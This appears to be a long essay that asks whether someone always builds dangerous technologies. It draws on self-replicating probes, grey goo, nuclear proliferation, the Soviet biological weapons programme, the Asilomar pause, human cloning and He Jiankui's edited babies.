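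Wiley (2011), in *The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth*, calls this the "voluntary refrainment" argument. It works only if every civilisation refrains. Hart had already said that no explanation based on alien customs could cover all civilisations at all times, and Ellery's reply is "It takes only one". If the galaxy has had a thousand capable civilisations and each had a 99% chance of refraining for good, the chance that all of them refrained is only about one in 23,000. For an even chance that all of them refrained, each would need about a 99.93% chance of doing so. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018), in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, make the same point about self-destruction, saying that the puzzle would remain if only 99% of civilisations destroyed themselves.

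Those figures treat the civilisations as independent. They wouldn't be if one could police the others, and Sagan thought advanced civilisations would stop such machines from spreading. A single enforcer might then be enough to stop the probes, just as a single builder would be enough to start them spreading. But the enforcer would have to act across a galaxy where a message takes up to 100,000 years to arrive. Some writers have suggested predator probes that hunt the others. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (Kipping, 2026) reports that, in a simulation, predators generally did not reduce the number of probes by much.

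Tipler answered Sagan on moral grounds in a 1986 letter to The New York Review of Books. He wrote that an intelligent machine would be a person, and that nobody may restrict a person's reproduction because its skin is metal. If he was right, civilisations ought to let such machines reproduce, but it doesn't follow that they would. A frightened civilisation might restrict them without considering whether it had the right to.

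A builder could also choose a safer form of probe. Ellery proposes error-correcting codes to prevent mutations and a limit on generations, modelled on the one that stops most animal cells from dividing indefinitely. After a set number of replications, a counter would cause the probe's memory to be destroyed. *The prospect of von Neumann probes* (2022), an editorial introducing a journal issue on the subject, concedes that cancer cells sometimes get round the natural limit and that a probe would need further protections that nobody has yet worked out. The limit must hold in every copy, because a single lineage without it could keep multiplying after the others had stopped.

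### What an empty sky can show

Kipping, an astronomer at Columbia University, recently extended Tipler's argument to the whole universe. In his model, each galaxy has a constant chance per year of launching something that spreads and makes the places it reaches uninhabitable. If X is the average number of launches whose effects should have reached a given place by now, the chance that the place is still untouched is e^(−X). In a universe that didn't expand,

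X = λT + (π/3)nλu³T⁴

Here λ is the launch rate per galaxy, T is the time since launches became possible, n is the number of galaxies per unit of volume, and u is the speed of spread. The first term covers launches from the galaxy itself, and the second covers launches from other galaxies. T appears to the fourth power because the number of launches grows with time and the volume each one fills grows with the cube of time.

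Kipping then allows for the expansion of the universe, which slows the spread. If launches became possible 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang and the probes travel at a tenth of the speed of light, one launch per million galaxies is enough to fill half the universe by today. If the probes travel near the speed of light, one launch per billion galaxies is enough. On Kipping's more cautious assumption that launches began 2.8 billion years later, the slower probes still need only one launch per 240,000 galaxies.

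The fact that we see no such machines may not mean that almost nobody launches them. If the machines prevent new observers from arising wherever they go, all observers will find themselves in regions the machines haven't reached, however few those regions are. Kipping notes that, on one common way of reasoning about this, we can infer very little from our existence about how much of the universe the machines have filled. Another approach gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers. If civilisations and launches rise and fall together, this approach favours a universe about 63% full, because a higher launch rate means more civilisations arise but also leaves less room for them. Philosophers haven't settled which approach is right, so it would be rash to infer a launch rate from what we see in the sky.

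A simpler possibility is that no one else is out there to build probes. Sandberg and colleagues think the Fermi paradox comes from multiplying single best guesses for very uncertain quantities. In their toy example, the chance of intelligent life at each star is the product of nine unknown factors, each anywhere from 0 to 0.2. Using the middle value, 0.1, for all nine gives about a hundred civilisations among a hundred billion stars and practically no chance of an empty galaxy. If each factor varies over its whole range, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few very low values are enough to make intelligent life extremely rare.

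Using its own estimates of the real uncertainties, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that we are alone in the galaxy at 52% before considering the lack of visitors or signals. Including that evidence raises the chance to between 53% and 99.6%, depending on which observations are used. The highest figure comes from the lack of settlement, and it assumes that civilisations able to spread would normally do so. That figure therefore can't serve as evidence that civilisations don't hold back, because it already assumes this.

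Our observations limit only the product of the number of civilisations that could build such probes and the chance that each does so successfully. The empty sky could mean that there were thousands of capable civilisations and nearly all refrained or failed, or that there were none, in which case it is no evidence about restraint. Sandberg and colleagues find that the lack of visitors should mostly lower our estimate of how often life begins, because that is the number we know least about. The empty sky therefore gives little support to either Sagan and Newman's hope that wise civilisations refrain or the fear that someone always builds.

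### A factory on the Moon

While these astronomers debated extraterrestrial life, NASA was considering a self-replicating machine. In the summer of 1980, a group of engineers and academics met at the University of Santa Clara to study advanced automation for space missions. One team designed a robotic factory for the Moon. A "seed" of about 100 tons would land, mine the lunar soil, make parts from it and grow into a full factory, which could then produce either goods or more factories. The factory would still need the parts that were hardest to make, such as computer chips, from Earth. This dependence would incidentally provide a means of control, because whoever withheld the chips could stop the copying.

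NASA never built the factory, probably because the agency had no Moon base for it to supply, the Space Shuttle was late and over budget, and no robot of 1980 could mine, refine, machine and assemble without people. A factory that keeps doubling also becomes worth its cost only after several doublings, and only if somebody wants enormous quantities of goods on the Moon. Fear seems to have played little part, although the study did raise the question of whether people would always be able to unplug such a system.

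The work has moved forward slowly since then. Ellery describes a modest 2002 experiment that demonstrated the self-assembly part of a replicating lunar rover. His own laboratory has 3D-printed electric motors and aims eventually to make them from lunar or asteroid material. In 2022 he called self-replicating probes "imminent", and in 2025 he still described the technology as a near-term capability. Nobody has yet shown a machine that makes all its own parts from raw rock. Ellery's immediate goal is industry on the Moon, which could have customers. Work on interstellar probes still consists only of papers and arguments, though there are many. Centauri Dreams' *What the Comments Taught Me* (July 2026) was still answering readers' objections to Tipler.

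### Grey goo

In his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler raised the same problem for machines on Earth. He proposed an "assembler", a machine much smaller than a living cell that would hold reactive molecules in exact positions so that they bonded where its designer wanted. With the right instructions, it could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

An assembler would have to copy itself, because one alone would be too slow to be useful. The chemist Richard Smalley later calculated that a single machine placing a billion atoms a second would need about 19 million years to make an ounce of anything. In Drexler's example, an assembler that copies itself in a thousand seconds has more than 68 billion descendants after ten hours. If their supplies lasted, they would outweigh the Earth in less than two days.

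Drexler worried about what assemblers might use as supplies. An assembler that could live off ordinary plants and animals might outcompete natural bacteria and, he wrote, reduce the living world to dust within days, an outcome he called "gray goo". He considered whether to stop the research, but concluded that a country that stopped would only leave the lead to others, so the responsible course was to get there first and build defences. This is the someone-will-build-it argument again, used as a reason to hurry. Fourteen years later, gray goo was among the dangers that led Joy to call for relinquishment.

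In 2000 Freitas calculated how fast such replicators could work. The limiting factor was heat. On his assumptions, breaking down living matter and rebuilding it as machinery releases about 100 megajoules per kilogram, so faster replicators would warm the planet more. He estimated that replicators slow enough to raise the world's temperature by only about 4°C would need some twenty months to consume all living matter. Faster ones would be detected sooner. Freitas concluded that people who were watching would have time to respond, but detecting a swarm is much easier than stopping it, and his defences were as hypothetical as the replicators. He also recommended an immediate international moratorium on building replicators that forage for themselves.

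Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the football-shaped carbon molecules called buckyballs, thought the danger was imaginary. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he gave two objections. A chemical reaction involves many atoms at once, so an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control them all, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit. They would also be too sticky, since an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

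Drexler answered that he had never proposed such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes (the parts of a cell that make proteins) already guide molecules into position without gripping every atom. In a 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley replied that enzymes work in water and can't make most of the materials engineers want, such as steel or silicon crystals. Drexler said his machines would work without water and position molecules mechanically, and that the comparison with enzymes showed only that guided chemistry was possible.

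Smalley's objections were strong against a machine that could put any atom anywhere, but weaker against one that uses a limited set of well-chosen reactions, which is closer to what Drexler had in mind. But Drexler hadn't shown that those reactions would be reliable or varied enough to build a complete copy. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council found that nobody could yet predict the error rates, speed or efficiency of such a system. Researchers can move single atoms on a surface with the tip of a scanning microscope, as IBM scientists did in 1989 when they spelled out the company's name in xenon atoms. That takes a large instrument run by people, and is still very far from an assembler that copies itself.

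### Factories that stay put

By then Drexler had changed the design. In 2004 he and Chris Phoenix argued in *Safe exponential manufacturing* that molecular manufacturing did not need free-living replicators. They proposed a benchtop factory with tiny machines fixed in place like tools on a production line. It would run on prepared chemicals and outside power and could not move, feed itself or evolve. It could make parts for a second factory, so production could still double, but only when people supplied the materials and gave the order.

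A free-living replicator would also have to find its own food, cope with whatever chemicals it met, carry its complete instructions and survive outdoors. Each of these abilities uses space and energy without improving the products, so a company selling the products would have good reason to leave out the abilities that make a replicator dangerous. Phoenix and Drexler still wanted governments to prohibit free-living replicators, and they expected weapons made in molecular factories to be a more serious problem than goo. That year Drexler said he wished he had never used the term.

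### Why neither machine exists

So far, the main obstacle to grey goo has been the difficulty of building self-replicating assemblers. Nobody has built the benchtop factory either, so this safer design can't yet have prevented grey goo by taking the market from assemblers. Drexler's critics may have been wrong that assemblers are impossible, but they were right that he had made them sound much closer than they were. Freitas's moratorium would have had no effect, because nobody was able to do what it prohibited.

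The lunar factory was also too hard for the engineers of 1980, and it had no customer. For an interstellar probe, the lack of reward seems a more fundamental obstacle than the engineering. Better robots could solve the engineering problems, but nobody alive would have a reason to pay for results 40,000 years from now. A government might still fund a probe if it cared about its distant descendants or feared somebody else's probes.

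These cases are therefore poor evidence about restraint, because nobody was able to build the machines. They also don't refute the version of the argument that sets no date, because forty-odd years is a short time. They do count against people who treated a design on paper as nearly a machine.

If molecular manufacturing ever becomes practical, the safer benchtop factory could remove a company's reason to build replicators that live on materials from their surroundings. Commercial rivalry would then support the forecast that someone will build molecular factories, but not the forecast that someone will build free-living replicators. Someone who wanted to cause destruction would still have a motive to build them.

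## Nuclear and biological weapons

Nuclear and biological weapons test the argument better than probes or assemblers, which nobody could have built, because dozens of governments have been able to build these weapons and historians know a good deal about what they decided. Supporters of the argument usually cite the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort that made the first atomic bombs, while its critics cite how few countries have such bombs eighty years later. Both sides cite biological weapons, because the United States gave them up voluntarily, while the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme as it signed a treaty against them.

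### A race with one runner

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus. Physicists elsewhere soon saw that a bomb might be possible, and that some of the people best placed to build it worked for Hitler. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt. The United States began the Manhattan Project in 1942, spent about $2 billion on it and employed more than 100,000 people. Makhijani, an American engineer who writes on nuclear policy, says the leading scientists joined for "one overarching reason", to get the bomb before Germany did.

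In 1942 the German army concluded that nobody could finish a bomb in time to affect the war, and German research continued only on a small scale. According to the Federation of American Scientists, British scientists learned as early as the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get a bomb, but they made little effort to tell the Americans, who did not believe what they were told. Late in 1944 an American intelligence team found German papers in Strasbourg that confirmed the British conclusion. Fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1939, and it was enough to start the project even though the danger turned out to be small.

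Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, left the bomb project when the reason for the race disappeared. He had justified the work to himself as a way to deter Hitler from using a bomb. He told the story in a 1985 article, excerpted by the US National Museum of Nuclear Science & History as *Rotblat Account*. In March 1944 he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say over dinner that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. By the end of the year it was clear that the Germans had abandoned their own project, and Rotblat sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview* describes him as the only scientist to leave for moral reasons.

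Glover thought that acts of moral independence could make it easier for others to refuse. Rotblat's departure could hardly have that effect, because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

Joy attributed the project's continuation to momentum. Rotblat discussed it with colleagues at the time and much later, and they gave more specific reasons. The most common was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove right. Others thought a bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these groups together were a minority, and that most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work.

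Rivalry with Germany therefore explains why the project began and moved so fast, but not why the Americans finished it. By 1945 they had spent most of the money, were still at war with Japan and expected trouble with the Soviet Union. An agreement to hold back might have removed the original motive in 1940, but by 1945 it would have had to address each of these other motives too.

The American bomb project also hastened the Soviet one. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing research on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this meant the Americans were working on a bomb. After Hiroshima, Stalin gave the Soviet project the highest priority. With help from spies at Los Alamos, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

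### How far the bomb spread

In his 1960 election campaign, John F. Kennedy said he expected ten, fifteen or twenty countries to have a nuclear capacity by the end of 1964 (Carnegie Endowment, *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation*, 2003). As president, he told a press conference on 21 March 1963 that he was "haunted by the feeling" that there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 and fifteen or twenty by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He also thought a president in the 1970s might face fifteen, twenty or twenty-five of them.

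| Date | Kennedy's figure | Countries with nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| End of 1964 | 10, 15 or 20 | 5 |
| 1970 | 10 | 6, counting Israel |
| 1975 | 15 or 20 | 6, or 7 counting India, which tested a device in 1974 |
| 2026 | none given | 9 |

The last number comes from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). The nine countries are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never acknowledged its weapons.

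People often quote the 1963 figures as a failed prediction, which is a little unfair. Kennedy was answering a question about a treaty to ban nuclear tests, and he attached the condition "unless we are successful". A partial test ban followed that August, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most countries joined as states without nuclear weapons, opened for signature in 1968, so his warning may have helped to prevent what it described. The 1960 forecast can't be defended in the same way, because by the end of 1964 the partial test ban had been in force for little more than a year, and it did not forbid anyone to own a bomb. Kennedy had assumed that too many of the countries able to build a bomb would do so.

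*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) lists 31 countries that at least explored the possibility of a nuclear weapons programme. Of these, 17 launched one (16, according to another summary of the paper) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. One of the ten, South Africa, later dismantled its bombs, so 22 of the 31 have no nuclear weapons today. Researchers who counted capacity instead of interest happened to get the same totals, finding that 31 countries developed the ability to build a bomb between 1939 and 2012 and that ten of them built one.

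Some of the 22 were forced to stop. Nazi Germany lost the war, and inspectors dismantled Iraq's programme after its defeat in 1991. Even so, most governments that considered the bomb decided against it or gave up along the way, which counts against the argument if it is read as a rule about every capable actor.

However, the argument requires only one builder. Of the 31 countries, 21 (68%) never acquired the bomb. If each had independently had a 68% chance of never acquiring it, the chance that all 31 would have gone without it would have been less than one in 100,000. Restraint by two countries in three has probably made nuclear war less likely, but it would have given almost no protection against a machine that endangers everyone as soon as one builder releases it.

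### Sweden and South Africa

Sweden came close to building nuclear weapons but never formally decided to do so. Its defence research institute began studying atomic weapons within weeks of Hiroshima. The country was neutral, lay across the Baltic from the Soviet Union, and had its own uranium. Swedish engineers planned reactors that could supply both electricity and plutonium for bombs. In 1954 the head of the armed forces publicly called for nuclear weapons, and the prime minister, Tage Erlander, was at first inclined to agree.

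His Social Democratic party split over the question, with its women's organisation leading the opposition. Around 1960 the government postponed the decision but let scientists continue research into protection against nuclear attack, a category broad enough to keep the option of a bomb open. During the delay the case for a bomb weakened. Air force officers saw that it would take money from their aircraft, and many in the military came to expect American help if the Soviets attacked. Imported American reactor technology was also cheaper than the domestic kind, and it came with inspections. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended the remaining work in the early 1970s.

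In 1955, a nuclear weapon was feasible for Sweden, the reward was plausible and the government was willing, so the argument would have predicted a Swedish bomb. Politicians could not agree and delayed the decision, and the reward shrank while they waited. But Swedish restraint depended partly on other countries' nuclear weapons. In 2024, Sweden joined NATO, an alliance that relies on American nuclear weapons. Tytti Erasto, a SIPRI researcher, told DW in 2026 that Swedish and Finnish nuclear policy had changed drastically since Russia invaded Ukraine and the two countries joined the alliance.

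South Africa is the only country to have built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. (Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up warheads they had inherited from the Soviet Union.) South Africa mined uranium and learned to enrich it. In 1977 a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari desert, and after protests from Moscow and Washington, South Africa abandoned the planned test. It kept developing the weapons, and by 1989 it had six and was working on a seventh.

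South Africa's government felt threatened and alone. Cuban troops with Soviet backing were fighting in Angola, on the border of South African-ruled Namibia, and apartheid had left the country under an arms embargo and without a dependable ally. The government apparently planned to reveal the bombs in an emergency to frighten Western governments into helping.

F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989 and soon ordered the bombs dismantled. By then the Cubans were leaving Angola under an agreement of December 1988, the Cold War was ending, and the bombs hindered South Africa's return to normal relations with other countries. Many observers also suspect that the white government did not want to hand nuclear weapons to its successor. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk revealed the former arsenal in March 1993. Inspectors from the International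 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) examined the plants and production records and eventually accepted his account.

Foreign pressure stopped South Africa from carrying out a test in 1977, but the programme continued because the government still thought it needed a bomb. It gave up the bombs when that need disappeared, although the technical work was done and keeping them would have cost little. Weapons programmes evidently do not always continue after the original reason for them is gone, as the work at Los Alamos did after Germany's defeat.

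### What held the others back

*The Strategic Logic of Nuclear Proliferation Appendix* (Monteiro and Debs, 2014) classifies possible nuclear states by the threats they faced, their strength relative to their adversaries and the protection they had from allies. Alliances probably did the most to restrain rich countries that could have built a bomb quickly. South Korea and Taiwan started weapons programs when they doubted American protection and stopped under pressure from the United States, which could threaten to withdraw what protection remained. Alliances did not stop Britain and France, which built bombs as NATO members because they did not want to depend entirely on Washington.

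Cost mattered when a state had only a moderate motive to build nuclear weapons. Swedish officers could see which aircraft they would lose to pay for them, and the threat they faced did not seem to justify it. Pakistan and North Korea were much poorer but more frightened, and they paid for the weapons anyway.

A nuclear bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and both are hard to make. This difficulty keeps out companies, terrorists and most poor countries, and slows everyone else. It can't explain restraint in countries like Japan or Germany, because every country with a civilian nuclear industry can produce the material (SIPRI, 2026). Yet *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) finds that countries with nuclear energy programmes have not been significantly more likely to pursue weapons, and attributes this to the political obstacles that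 such programmes create.

Inspections address the fear that a neighbour is secretly building a bomb. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries without nuclear weapons let the IAEA check that nobody diverts material from civilian plants to weapons. Kaplow, a political scientist, describes the treaty's membership as near-universal and compliance as high, though some of the countries that comply never wanted a bomb. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. Iraq was a member throughout the 1980s while it worked on a bomb in places the inspectors did not visit. The IAEA has since gained wider rights of access in countries that agree to them.

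The effect of norms, the shared sense that owning nuclear weapons is wrong or disreputable, is the hardest to measure. Swedish campaigners had an effect before any treaty existed, so moral objections can't have been merely a cover for self-interest. But Sweden had time to debate the question. Norms seem to restrain governments most when they are undecided and least when they think their survival is at stake.

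By 2026 several of these restraints had weakened. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February, and in May the conference to review the Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row. SIPRI estimates that there were 12,187 warheads in January, far below the Cold War peak, but expects the long decline to reverse.

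In June 2025 Israel and then the United States attacked Iran's nuclear facilities to keep it from getting a bomb. SIPRI considers that the attacks undermined this purpose because they ended the IAEA's continuous monitoring. Bombing can delay a programme, but afterwards other governments know less about whether it has resumed. No country has joined the nine nuclear-armed states since North Korea's first test in 2006. However, SIPRI's director, Karim Haggag, says that influential people, including some world leaders, now advocate nuclear weapons as a guarantee against attack.

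### The American renunciation and the treaty

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. Its programme had just reached fruition after 25 years of effort, according to *Biological warfare*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a history by Ed Regis. Over the next three years the Americans destroyed their whole stockpile, though they continued research on defence.

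One official reason for giving up biological weapons was that they were "unpredictable". Germs copy themselves, so an attacker who releases a contagious one can't be sure where it will stop. Nixon could also threaten nuclear retaliation against anyone who used germs against Americans. The United States gave up little it needed and, as Joy later stressed, stopped developing a weapon that poorer enemies could copy.

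Britain proposed an international ban on biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed it until 1971, then negotiated the final wording with the Americans. Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, points out that the two governments removed two important provisions from the British draft, one banning research and one allowing on-site inspection. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it came into force in March 1975. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

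### The Soviet programme

At the end of 1971, a few months before the signing, the Soviet leadership approved a massive expansion of its biological weapons programme. By Leitenberg's account, the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. Some belonged to the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, and others to Biopreparat, a new and ostensibly civilian organisation. Several plants were ready to begin making thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war.

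Western intelligence services learned little about this during the 1970s, and what they did learn was often of doubtful value, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of a book by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas. In 1979 an anthrax outbreak killed at least 66 people in the city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Americans suspected a military accident but couldn't prove it.

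The proof came from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the main institutes, who defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme. British and American leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government to close it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Mikhail Gorbachev denied that it existed, although Politburo papers show that he knew about it. His successor in the Kremlin, Boris Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued until March of that year. He promised to abolish it and dismiss the officers responsible, but Leitenberg says he did neither, and nobody outside knows when or whether all the work ended. Even a leader who wants restraint may not be able to impose it on an organisation that has hidden its work for decades.

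### Why the Soviets continued

The Soviet decision papers remain secret, and the scientists who have talked to historians did not attend the meetings where the decisions were made. Their accounts still support several explanations.

Many Soviet officials did not believe that the Americans had stopped, and American agencies had given them reason to doubt it. From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed false information about American chemical and biological weapons research to Soviet intelligence. After Nixon's announcement they had a double agent report that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. The White House and the CIA learned of this only in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

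It is unclear how much damage the deception did. *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), the Bangor Daily News report on the book, says that Soviet officials appear to have increased production of one weapon because they falsely believed the Americans were doing the same. But Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not influence the decision to violate the treaty. Both can be true, since a false belief can raise the output of a programme that its leaders already intended to keep. The Americans had stopped, but without inspection they had no accepted way to show it. Inspection would have protected their credibility and exposed Soviet cheating.

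Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today’s Russia*, writes that ambitious scientists played a large part in the program. Soviet biology had fallen far behind under Stalin and Khrushchev, who supported Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a brilliant and well-connected chemist, wanted money to catch up. He reportedly said that if you "offer one weapon" to the Central Committee "you'll get full support", but that offering ten medicines would get you nothing. Zilinskas can't vouch for the quotation, but thinks Ovchinnikov probably told the leadership that the American military was likely to turn the new genetics into weapons. If so, the claim that a rival would build them was partly a way to raise funds, and officials had no way to check it.

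Soviet generals were receptive because they thought the military balance favoured the United States and because their troops had fought the Chinese along the border in 1969. But rivalry can't be the whole explanation, because the programme began in 1928, when, according to Leitenberg, no other country had one. It is also unclear what the weapons were for. The Soviet military could not deliver them to the United States beyond Alaska, which left Europe and China as targets, and Soviet nuclear weapons could already reach both.

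The earlier American work did help the Soviets. Almost every line of research they pursued after 1972 had already appeared in the American programme before 1969, and the Americans had been careless about what they published. The Soviets could still use this work after Nixon's decision ended the supply of new ideas.

### Why inspection is harder for biology

A country that makes its own nuclear material needs large and unusual plants, which inspectors and satellites can look for. A full test is also hard to conceal, and satellite images exposed South Africa's test site in the Kalahari. Biological weapons work is easier to hide because it can go on in buildings that look like vaccine factories, with much of the same equipment. Western governments needed Pasechnik to tell them what his institute, one of dozens, did.

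More actors could probably make biological weapons than nuclear ones, though no count for biological weapons is as good as Bleek's for nuclear weapons. SIPRI warns that advances in AI, synthetic biology and laboratory automation are making the life sciences more accessible. But actors with access to materials can still fail. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with money and trained scientists, tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s and did not succeed.

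The weapons also differ in how useful they are to a government. A nuclear arsenal can deter an invasion if enemies know or suspect it exists. The Soviets hid their biological weapons, so they could not deter anyone with them, and using them would have risked infection at home and nuclear retaliation. Low military value may be the main reason most countries have not pursued biological weapons. That low value also makes a treaty without inspection look more successful than it is, because most members were not tempted to break it.

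The Biological Weapons Convention failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which had the largest known programme. Requiring inspections might not have restrained it either, because it would probably have refused to sign. But a refusal in 1972 would at least have warned other governments, whereas its signature concealed the programme's expansion.

The convention had 190 members by the end of 2025 and still has no inspectorate. A plan to add inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected it. Since 2023, a working group has been negotiating on subjects that include compliance and verification. SIPRI reports that procedural disputes prevented the group from adopting a substantive report in 2025. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (Nuclear Threat Initiative, 2026) described the state of the talks after the group's August 2026 session. There was progress on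 a body to review new science, but deep disagreement over controls on exports of materials and technology. The group had five negotiating days left to finish its recommendations for a conference in 2027.

Russia offers some evidence of what inspection could achieve. In September 1992 it agreed to let American and British visitors into its military biological facilities, but its negotiators stalled until the talks ended in 1996. Foreigners did gain access to the civilian Biopreparat and agriculture ministry sites, because American and European governments paid to convert them to peaceful work. Leitenberg says the foreigners could then confirm that the work there was legitimate. The three main military laboratories stayed closed, and without visits, American officials were still questioning Russia's compliance more than twenty years later.

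## Human cloning and heritable genome editing

Only a few dozen governments have ever been able to build a nuclear bomb. Cloning a person or editing a human embryo requires a fertility clinic and a good molecular biology laboratory, and the world has thousands of both. The work is also much cheaper than building a bomb, and a country doesn't weaken its defenses by forgoing it. If having many capable actors is enough to ensure that one of them goes ahead, someone should clone a person or edit an embryo even without an arms race.

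### The pause of 1974

Biologists had paused their own research once before. In July 1974 Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, and ten colleagues asked scientists around the world to put off two kinds of experiment with recombinant DNA. One kind would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not have in nature. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Berg's group worried that the altered bacteria might escape and multiply. As far as anyone knows, nobody broke the pause.

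The moratorium lasted about seven months. At the Asilomar conference in February 1975, participants agreed that most of the work could restart under precautions matched to its danger, such as sealed laboratories and strains of bacteria too weak to survive outside them, but they kept a few experiments off limits. The US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into detailed rules in 1976, then relaxed them in later years as the feared accidents did not happen. By 1978 researchers had made human insulin in bacteria.

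Work resumed because biologists badly wanted the results and had found a safer way to get them. The pause was short, and few laboratories had yet mastered the technique. The pause is good evidence that capable actors can stop together for some months, but we can infer little from it about whether they would give something up permanently.

### Why nobody has cloned a person

To clone a mammal, a biologist removes the nucleus from an egg, replaces it with the nucleus of a cell from the animal they want to copy, starts the egg dividing and places the embryo in a surrogate mother. In 1996, Scottish researchers used this method on 277 sheep eggs, transferred 29 embryos and got one lamb, Dolly.

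Cloning monkeys took two more decades. In January 2018 a team in Shanghai announced two healthy macaques cloned from the cells of a fetus. The team had transferred 79 embryos to 21 surrogates. When it used cells from adult monkeys, it transferred 181 embryos to 42 surrogates, and only two babies were born, both of which soon died. The result with adult cells matters more for human cloning, because almost anyone who wanted a clone would want one of somebody already born.

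The first half of the method works in humans. In 2013 scientists in Oregon made cloned human embryos and took stem cells from them. Nobody has shown that a cloned baby exists. Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of a religious movement that believes extraterrestrials created life on Earth, announced the birth of one in December 2002 but never let anyone test the child.

Many countries ban human reproductive cloning. Japan's cloning act of 2000 prohibits placing a cloned embryo in a uterus, and South Africa's National Health Act also bans reproductive cloning, according to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026). The United States has no federal statute against it, although some states have laws against it and the Food and Drug Administration holds that anyone who tried would need its permission. Legal bans therefore can't fully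 explain why no one is known to have cloned a person.

The failure rates would put off most doctors, who would have to recruit dozens of women for pregnancies likely to end in miscarriage or a dying newborn. There is also little to gain, since infertile couples can use IVF or donors, and a grieving parent would get the dead child's genetic twin, born years later into a different life. Companies do clone animals, because customers want the clones and accept the failures. Dog owners pay about $50,000 for a clone, and breeders clone cattle and polo ponies. If cloning a person became as safe as IVF, the bans would face a harder test than they have so far.

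### The first edited babies

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of sperm, eggs or embryos and then starting a pregnancy, so that the child can pass the change on. It became a practical possibility in June 2012, when the Berkeley biochemist Jennifer Doudna and her colleagues showed how to use CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place.

He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, tried it five years later. *The untold story of the 'circle of trust'* (Cohen, 2019) describes how he recruited couples in which the husband had HIV and offered to edit their embryos to disable CCR5, the gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter immune cells. Clinics already prevent infection from the father by washing the sperm. He Jiankui wanted the edit to protect the children from catching the virus later in life, which people can avoid in other ways. Twin girls were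 born in October 2018, and a third edited child followed from another pregnancy.

He knew the objections. In January 2017 he told a meeting in California that creating gene-edited humans before solving the safety problems would be "extremely irresponsible behavior". Five weeks later he applied to a hospital for ethical approval to create them.

A Chinese guideline already prohibited editing embryos for reproduction, as *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* explains. Provincial investigators quoted in *Making sense of it all* concluded that He Jiankui had forged ethical review papers. They also found that his team had sent healthy people to take blood tests in place of the couples, because the rules barred people with HIV from fertility treatment. A court convicted him and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. According to *Human genome editing*, all three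 pleaded guilty, and He Jiankui received three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan (about $430,000).

### The people who knew

He Jiankui hid his work from the public, but some of his peers knew about it. His publicist, Ryan Ferrell, later listed about sixty people outside the study who knew or suspected what He was doing before the news broke. Stephen Quake, a Stanford scientist who had once supervised He, advised him against the experiment, but replied "Wow, that's quite an achievement!" when he heard of the pregnancy. Craig Mello, a Nobel laureate, warned He that he was risking the child's health and asked to "not be kept in the loop". Greely, a legal scholar at Stanford, names several academics who had hints or direct knowledge of the work and said nothing publicly (Greely 2019).

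Joy thought that giving up a technology would require scientists to be willing to report on one another. These scientists argued with He Jiankui in private but did not report him. Some may not have known whom to tell. The official advice was also less firm than it later seemed. In early 2017, a committee of the US national academies had concluded that trials of heritable editing "might be permitted" under strict criteria. As in the unilateralist's curse, the decision fell to the person who thought most highly of the idea, even though people he respected had argued against it.

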